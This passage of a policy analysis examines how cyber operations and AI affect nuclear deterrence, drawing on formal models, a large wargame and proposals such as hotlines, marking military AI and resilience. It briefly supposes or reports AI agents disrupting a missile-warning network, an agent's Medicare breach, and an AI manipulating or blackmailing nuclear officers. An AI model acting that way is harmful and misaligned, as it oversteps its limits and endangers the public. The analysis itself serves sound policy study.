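If w = 10, c = 0, s = −10 and d = −100, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9. If only one state can stop more than 90 percent of attacks, and both know this, that state always stands firm and the other submits. If nuclear war is much worse than submission, as most leaders presumably believe, the threshold is close to 1, and a cyberattack would have to be almost perfect to change the game.

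Below the threshold, one possible outcome is that each state stands firm some of the time, so its rival cannot predict what it will do. The table compares that outcome with what happens when both states are above the threshold.

| Chance that each side can stop the other's attack | Both stand firm | Both nuclear attacks succeed | Only one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 50% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
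| 95% | 100% | 0.25% | 9.5% |

Soper focuses on full nuclear exchanges, in which both states' attacks succeed. Below the threshold, cyber capabilities do not change the probability of a full exchange, because the states stand firm more often and this exactly cancels out the protection the capabilities provide. When both states are above the threshold, a full exchange becomes less likely.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because if only one nuclear attack succeeds, the model treats the outcome as if the state it hit had submitted. The chance that at least one nuclear attack succeeds, shown in the last column, rises from 1 percent to 3 percent in the second row and to nearly 10 percent in the third.

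Soper also considers a version in which neither state knows how good the other's hackers are. Suppose A has no useful cyber capability and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B can stop 95 percent of A's attacks. If A expects B to stand firm only when B has this capability, A does better to stand firm, because B will probably submit. With the payoffs above, this holds as long as A puts the chance below about 69 percent. But in the 30 percent of cases where B does have the capability, neither side backs down, although A would have submitted if it had known. Gartzke and Lindsay think a secret advantage can lead to war in this way.

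### Systems with two jobs

A state may also threaten a rival's nuclear forces without meaning to. Armed forces often use the same satellites and communications networks for nuclear and conventional operations, which specialists call *entanglement*. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) summarises the argument of James Acton, a nuclear security expert, that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides would have strong reasons to attack these shared systems to win the conventional battle. The victim might conclude that its enemy was preparing to destroy its nuclear forces.

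Spying can cause the same fear before any fighting starts. Suppose American hackers enter a Chinese communications network to track ships near Taiwan, and the network also carries orders to nuclear missile crews. Chinese investigators who find the intrusion have to decide whether the hackers were after information about the ships or access to the nuclear orders. As with Volt Typhoon, technical evidence may not settle the question. In a crisis the investigators would have few suspects to consider, but knowing that the hackers were American would make the worst interpretation more frightening.

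Entanglement also makes an intruder's explanation less convincing. A government could truthfully say that its hackers were interested only in ships, but it would say the same if they were preparing a nuclear attack.

### The 580-player wargame

Schneider and colleagues ran their game twelve times, at places including Stanford University, the Naval War College and Sandia National Laboratories, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. The players formed 115 teams. About 71 percent were American, and 56 percent had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About 16 percent had nuclear expertise and 15 percent had cyber expertise.

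Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was in a dispute with an equally powerful nuclear neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State incites an uprising in a region of Our State, seizes the region, and threatens to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep it. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, the team chose from a list of sixteen actions and wrote a plan, and each player filled in a survey. The two scenarios together took about three hours.

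The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had only an exploit that could cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some had only a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had an equivalent exploit against them. The rest had both or neither. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words. Either attack had a high probability of success, but nobody knew how long its effects would last.

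| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half as often | – | – |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

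In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations. In the second, about 85 percent of teams launched air attacks and 81 percent put nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 percent used nuclear weapons. One player who had pushed for nuclear use reported being overruled and impeached as head of government.

Teams with an exploit mainly used it for *counterforce*, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces or the system that commands them. Of the 43 teams that described counterforce plans in the second scenario, 20 relied on a cyberattack alone, 19 combined one with other attacks, such as air strikes on nuclear weapons, and only four planned no cyberattack. Many players considered the exploit less likely to cause escalation than other options because it was covert, even though its purpose was to disarm a nuclear state during a war.

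The exploit was so attractive that in the second scenario a little over 30 percent of the teams without one still planned a cyberattack on Other State's NC3, though nothing in their briefing suggested that they could carry it out.

By contrast, among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

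But some teams feared losing control of their nuclear weapons, so they planned to let lower-level commanders launch them or to automate the decision. One team ordered commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State about the order. The order might deter a hacker, but it could also start a nuclear war if a commander mistook a computer failure for a cyberattack.

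### How much the game can prove

If the researchers divided the teams evenly, each condition had only about 29, so 21 percent is about six teams and 11 percent is about three. A gap that size would arise by chance nearly half the time. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is much harder to explain by chance. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons had one would be only about 1 in 700. However, zero nuclear uses in 29 teams is consistent with a true rate of almost 10 percent, so the game does not prove that vulnerable leaders would never strike first.

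No one played Other State. Teams submitted a plan for each scenario and never saw a response, so the game could not show how two frightened governments would react to each other. But many teams wrote plans that depended on what Other State did next, which suggests they were thinking ahead.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the exploit was also unrealistically strong. They doubt such an attack would be possible unless a state had built a highly centralised command system with very few backups. They chose a strong exploit because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely affect behaviour, and if a weak one had shown no effect, they might not have known how to interpret the result.

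That choice makes the findings on overconfidence and restraint harder to interpret. Schneider and colleagues think exploits made teams overconfident, but they had told those teams that the exploit would probably work. The teams that invented an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. The vulnerability could cut off a team's ability to launch, so some teams may have held back because they thought they couldn't launch. A real government would more likely find a suspicious program in one part of its network and not know what the program could do.

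The game also did not test Gartzke and Lindsay's most dangerous case, because every vulnerable team knew it was vulnerable. It did test the other half of their argument, that a state with a secret advantage will take more risks with a nuclear-armed enemy. Teams with that advantage did take more risks, at least in the game.

### Why the shape of the network matters

If only a centralised system is open to such a devastating attack, the danger of a cyber threat could depend on the network's design. Schneider developed this idea in the 2026 article, where she distinguishes three ways that nuclear war could begin. A state may use nuclear weapons deliberately, as part of its strategy. It may use them inadvertently, because it misinterprets an attack in a conventional war. Or somebody may launch a weapon by accident, without a decision by the state.

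| | A few large hubs with few links | Many small nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems are entangled | Inadvertent use is most likely | Accidental use is most likely |
| They are separate | Deliberate use is most likely | Hardest to disable, but least efficient and most expensive |

The bottom left cell most resembles the wargame. An attacker who knows which hub controls the nuclear forces, and that everything depends on it, can be fairly confident of disabling them. Extra links reduce that confidence quickly. If an exploit has an 80 percent chance of blocking any one route for a launch order, the chance of blocking every route is 33 percent with five independent routes and 11 percent with ten.

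The routes may be less independent than they look. Schneider warns that several kinds of weapon may contain the same chip or depend on the same satellite navigation system, so one flaw could affect them all. An attacker would probably need years to get a corrupted part into the supply chain, but would then have good reason to expect a first strike to succeed.

According to Schneider, modern warning networks are much harder to blind than the few satellites that states once relied on, because they combine data from many sensors. But the data goes to a small number of processing centres, which also serve conventional forces and are therefore tempting targets in a conventional war. Command centres are also few, because letting more people order a launch would make an unauthorised attack harder to prevent, even though it would also make the system harder to disable.

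Schneider thinks the most dangerous attacks would leave the network running but corrupt its data. Officers who discover a few false readings may stop trusting the real ones, and in a crisis they may have only minutes to decide. Her table of risks comes from network theory and has not been tested in the way the wargame tested ideas about fear and confidence. Outsiders would also struggle to test it on real command systems because their layouts are secret.

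### Could AI find the hidden weapons?

A state has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. Submarines and mobile launchers provide much of this capability because they are hard to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI-based intelligence could make them much easier to find. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, describes two possible methods: satellites that detect submarine wakes, and large numbers of autonomous sensors in the sea.

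An attacker that had found the weapons would still have to destroy them all at nearly the same moment, before the defender could order a retaliatory strike with any that were left. According to the forum post, an attacker might also have to use many warheads on large areas of ocean to be sure of destroying the submarines. China, with about 600 warheads, would run out much sooner than the United States.

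Suppose a country has ten submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 33 percent chance of destroying all 110. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this confidence matters so much. If π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of attacking, the strike pays only if success is worth more than

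V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π.

With I = 10 and D = 1,000, a leader who thinks π is 33 percent would attack only for something worth more than about 2,060, which is about twice the damage from retaliation. If the leader thinks π is 95 percent, the figure falls to about 63.

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that no leader could have good grounds for such confidence. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on untested assumptions. Drawing on work by Edward Geist, Fearon adds that a defender can always make the problem harder with decoys.

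The defender has many other options. It could keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, beyond the reach of antisubmarine forces. It could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country, though these options would create new dangers. Russia has responded to worries about American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

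Fearon is also sceptical about hacking NC3. A cyberattack would probably disable a command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. The defender could disconnect more of the system from outside networks and, for messages that must travel by radio, combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a reason not to rely on encryption alone, but they would not affect the printed codes, whose security does not depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. But Fearon admits to having no good answer if an AI could manipulate or blackmail the officers who run the system.

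### The case that AI could end the stalemate

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could allow one nuclear power to disarm another. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then deploy the systems it needed for a counterforce strike before a state with weaker AI could build countermeasures.

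The countermeasures Fearon describes take time to build, and a state that is falling behind might not have that time. This is a better challenge to his argument than a prediction that AI will be able to find every submarine. The pace of AI progress in 2026 makes a wide gap between countries easier to imagine.

However, even if cheaper hardware gave an attacker ten times as many sensors and missiles, the attacker still could not rehearse the real attack. It would also have to build and deploy much of that equipment, which could give its rival some warning. Decoys would also become cheaper for a defender with access to similar AI. Faster research at AI laboratories is only weak evidence that factories and shipyards will speed up as much.

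Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed alongside Nikita Lalwani by 80,000 Hours, said that as long as nuclear deterrence lasts, even a state far ahead in AI will have to respect what its nuclear-armed rivals might do. If AI undermined deterrence, that state might be able to threaten and dominate them. This argument gives a state that is behind in AI good reason to worry about even a small chance that Pimpale is right.

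### Why an untestable claim can still alarm a rival

Fearon's strongest point is that nobody can test a disarming strike. That should discourage the attacker, but it does less to reassure the defender, who can't prove that the strike would fail and must also guess what the attacker's leaders believe. Those beliefs may matter more than what the technology can do, as Karl Mueller argues about the AI race. In the wargame, nearly a third of the teams without an exploit planned around one they had only imagined, so a defender could reasonably doubt that a rival's leaders would wait for proof that a strike would work.

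A frightened state can make war more likely without attacking. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection of articles in the *Texas National Security Review*, says such a state could launch its missiles as soon as it received warning of an attack, or let field commanders use them without further orders. Either would make a disarming strike against it harder, but would also make a mistake more dangerous.

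The introduction retells an incident from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base in Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and the wrong alarm sounded at Volk Field in Wisconsin, signalling to crews that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

AI might help catch such mistakes. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and check information. But designers have very few real nuclear crises to train an AI on, and officers may trust its warnings too much or too little. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) warns that states are already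 integrating AI into nuclear systems without the safeguards they need to manage the consequences.

A false belief could make these precautions look sensible. Suppose, to invent an example, that there is a 1 percent chance in a given year that a rival can disarm a country, and a 5 percent chance that it would try if it could. The yearly risk of a disarming strike is then 0.05 percent. Putting missiles on permanent alert might remove that risk but add a 0.1 percent risk of a mistaken launch, which would double the total danger. But a leader who overestimated the rival's AI, and put the chance that it could disarm the country at 10 percent, would estimate the risk of a strike at 0.5 percent and order the alert.

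## What lowers the danger when capabilities cannot be verified?

Governments can make war less likely even though they can't easily correct a rival's exaggerated fears by opening their arsenals to inspectors. They can give the rival a better estimate of their forces, help it find out who caused an incident, reduce what it would gain by striking first, or give its leaders more time to decide.

### Hotlines and notifications

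A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting arms. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one, a hotline between their leaders, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they signed another, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres by their warships.

*AI and International Stability* (2021), an early analysis from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), used these precedents to suggest measures for military AI. The measures included direct talks between armed forces, a hotline for incidents involving autonomous weapons, and an agreement that people would make every decision to launch nuclear weapons.

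Governments have since done some of this. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

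Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI development. She therefore judges it as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control.

The channel could help Washington and Beijing determine who caused an incident and give them more time to do so. A week before the agreement, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

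How much a call could achieve in those minutes depends on what the caller can offer. Suppose an AI agent is disrupting China's missile-warning network, and Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington ordered it. An American official calls to deny this. If an innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one would do so 90 percent of the time, Beijing's estimate falls only to 47 percent. Now suppose the official also hands over the agent's logs and a way to shut it down. If innocent governments would do all of this 80 percent of the time and guilty ones 20 percent, the estimate falls from 50 percent to 20 percent.

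The logs might reveal American secrets, but far fewer than a permanent inspection system would, and the United States could decide what to hand over in each case. But American officials could not hand over logs from an agent they did not know about. Australia did not learn of the OpenAI agent's Medicare breach for about three months. A hotline between governments would therefore help little in such cases unless companies quickly report incidents to their own governments.

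Officials also have to be willing to use the line. CNAS notes that military talks are hardest to hold when trust is low, which is when countries most need them. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for starting talks before a crisis.

The record of such measures is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters between their ships and aircraft in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. India and China fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements meant to prevent it, but their soldiers mostly kept earlier promises not to use firearms, which CNAS thinks probably saved lives.

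### Which broken promises would show?

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, argues that states keep promises about weapons mainly because they fear that a rival will respond in kind. It cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little difference. But a state can respond only to violations it notices, so promises about AI and cyber operations are much easier to enforce when violations can be detected.

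| Promise | What it could improve | Could a rival see a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Report AI incidents | Attribution, time to decide | Only if the incident comes to light in some other way |
| Keep people in control of nuclear launches | Incentive to strike, time to decide | Probably not before a launch |
| Stay out of NC3 networks | Incentive to strike, time to decide | Only if the victim finds the intruder and identifies it |
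| Follow rules of behaviour for autonomous ships and aircraft | Attribution | Yes, if its forces are close enough to watch |
| Mark autonomous ships and aircraft | Estimate, attribution | It could see a missing mark, but not always a false one |

CNAS proposes an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave, because a rival can watch what a drone does even if it can't read the drone's code. One possible rule is that an autonomous ship may fire only if someone fires at it first. If every navy followed it, two such ships could meet without starting a fight. A country could also announce the rule without waiting for others to agree, which would at least tell them how to avoid being fired on.

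Rules on how weapons are used tend to fail when following them becomes dangerous. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany at first tried to comply, but a submarine on the surface was an easy target even for a lightly armed merchant ship, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A navy could similarly program its drones to follow the rules in peacetime and load different software when war begins.

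A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches is almost impossible to verify. But CNAS thinks a rival's cheating would do fairly little harm, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep people in control. For the same reason, the promise may change very little.

A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack would be the most tempted to cheat on a ban on automated retaliation systems. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to retaliate if its leaders were killed. Such a system can start a war by mistake, but it can also let frightened leaders wait, because they know that retaliation will follow even if they die. CNAS therefore warns that a ban could make some leaders more likely to launch first or to react to a false alarm.

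A promise to stay out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would address the danger more directly, and violations would sometimes be discovered. If the victim had an independent 30 percent chance of finding each hidden foothold, it would have about an 83 percent chance of finding at least one of five. The victim would still have to identify the intruder and decide whether a break-in at a network that serves both nuclear and conventional forces violated the promise.

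An accident could end this kind of restraint. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. An AI agent that strayed into a launch network could have a similar effect, so a promise to stay out of NC3 would be safer if the two sides had a working hotline.

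### Marking military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, would extend the idea of marking weapons to military AI in general. They think a limit on AI would need inspections that revealed too much, so they would leave AI unlimited and require only that military AI be easy to tell from civilian AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set and enforce the standards.

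The cartel could require military AI to run on special chips or on networks with no connection to civilian ones. It could require a watermark, a cryptographic identifier in the software that an inspector could check. It could also require military AI, but not civilian AI, to make decisions in a way people can follow. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards before members sold them advanced military AI. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, already sets similar conditions.

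Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells for more, and some large retailers will not buy any other kind. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond dealers benefit from the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme in which the customs services of 86 countries do enforcement that the dealers could not do themselves. AI companies might have similar reasons to join, since governments are large customers and can write the standards into their contracts.

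One objection to marking military systems is that a state can leave its secret ones unmarked. Suppose ten of a country's 100 data centres do military work. If the country marks eight of them, only two of the other 92 are military, so a rival has much less reason to suspect any particular civilian site. But the rival doesn't know that the number is two, and those two probably contain whatever the country most wants to hide. The marks would also show an attacker which eight sites to hit first.

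Vaynman and Volpe accept that states will be tempted to cheat, but they think a cartel could survive if a cheating state could keep its advantage secret only briefly and could not gain much from it. They also assume that the first country to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. Faster progress, such as METR found at Anthropic, makes these conditions harder to meet, because a state then gains more from a secret lead of a few months.

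They compare the cartel to the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which Iran found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. The comparison is weaker for AI, since enriching uranium takes special equipment and leaves physical traces, while a watermark is easy to leave out. Separate chips and networks would be somewhat harder to avoid, especially if an army had designed its weapons around them. Marking would therefore mostly clear up honest confusion and do much less against a government determined to deceive.

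### Protect, threaten or reassure

A state that cannot remove a rival's doubts can still try to persuade the rival not to act on them. Karl Mueller, writing about attacks on AI development in the same collection, describes three ways to do this.

| Approach | What a state might do | Why a rival might hold back | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Harden, hide or spread out its AI sites, or disable the rival's weapons first | The attack would probably fail | The state pays in advance, and the rival can choose a target that is still exposed |
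| Threaten | Promise to retaliate | The attack would cost too much | The rival may not believe the threat, or may expect to stay anonymous |
| Reassure | Share technology, be open about its AI work, offer rewards for restraint | Peace would be better than war | Suspicions change slowly, and a state can break its promises |

Mueller expects states to combine these approaches, but they can conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested leaving AI sites open to attack, so that a rival knows it could punish any misuse. A government can't do that and harden the same sites. Mueller adds that leaving sites open would be difficult in the United States because the AI industry is large, has many backups and is mostly privately owned.

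Openness about military capabilities may reassure a rival, but it can also help the rival attack. CNAS finds a similar problem with sharing methods for testing military AI, because better testing will make a rival's weapons more effective as well as less prone to accidents. Threats are also risky, because the forces that make them believable can be used to strike first.

Hardening a data centre, for example with a thicker roof, protects it without threatening anyone, although it gives a rival no evidence of peaceful intentions. Hiding the data centre protects it by leaving the rival less able to estimate what is there. A state that moves its AI work underground because it fears sabotage may therefore look as if it is preparing a secret bid for dominance.

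Mueller thinks better attribution has no such drawback, although in the model by Baliga and colleagues it can occasionally encourage attacks.

### Riding out an attack

In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, applies this idea to AI. It would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Its goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

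The earlier calculation of when a preventive attack pays shows how resilience could help. A rival thinks there is a probability q that a dangerous project exists. The project would cost the rival 40, and attacking costs c. Let r be the chance that an attack would stop the project. The attack pays if

q·r·40 > c.

| Cost of attack, c | Chance of success, r | How sure the rival must be that the project exists |
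|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | More than 37.5% |
| 15 | 50% | More than 75% |
| 15 | 30% | Attack never pays |
| 2 | 50% | More than 10% |

If attacking costs 15, halving the chance of success doubles how certain the rival must be that the project exists before it attacks. At a 30 percent chance of success, even a rival that was certain would not attack. But if a covert cyberattack cost only 2, the defender would have to push the chance of success down to 5 percent to deter it. Mueller likewise argues that a state has little reason not to try an attack that costs little, however unlikely it is to succeed. Resilience should therefore deter missile strikes on data centres better than it deters cyberattacks.

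An agreement to limit AI could, in theory, have the same effect. If it halved the damage the rival expected from the project, from 40 to 20, the rival would again need to be more than 75 percent sure before attacking. But the rival would have to trust that the other side was keeping to the limit, which it cannot verify. A country can make itself more resilient without an agreement, and resilience still helps if the rival cheats.

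Resilience also gives leaders more time, because a government that expects its AI industry and its forces to survive a first attack can wait for better evidence before it responds. But resilience deters an attack only if the rival knows about it, so a country has to show some of its defences. It also has to persuade private companies to pay for backups that make them less efficient. And if AI itself becomes dangerous because developers are racing, resilience may reduce the damage, but only limiting the race would address the cause.

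Mazarr combines the two approaches in a proposal called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that trust is too low for such promises to solve the problem alone, so he relies mainly on resilience. He also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each side would find the other harder to assess and might mistake the other's spying for preparation for sabotage.

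### Disclosure by AI companies

In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would give outsiders a better view of leading AI companies. He wants countries to agree on it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office describes the compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. Governments would also agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

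Prompt reports could make a hotline more useful, because officials would know sooner if a company's agent had caused an incident. Britain also plans to require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The government has promised only to review whether the rule should cover its own services, although its welfare department had just suffered an attack that Burnham thought AI tools had made possible.

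Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines possible legislation for AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would include testing, auditing, and independent evaluators inside laboratories with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry.

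Neither proposal, as announced, includes inspection of military programmes. The British announcement concerns developers and does not mention armed forces, even though military AI is a priority for Britain. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argue in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain's military AI effort needs its own safeguards.

Checks on companies could still reveal something about military AI, because an army may start from a commercial model. Before any army adapts the model, an evaluator might learn that it is good at finding software flaws. But the evaluator would not normally see how the army adapted it. Government laboratories and stockpiles of exploits could also remain out of view.

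A foreign government would also have to rely on what the evaluators could publish, which may leave out the most useful evidence, as METR's report on Anthropic did. American legislation would not put evaluators inside a Chinese military laboratory, so Beijing would have to agree to similar checks, and Washington would have to decide whether to believe the results.
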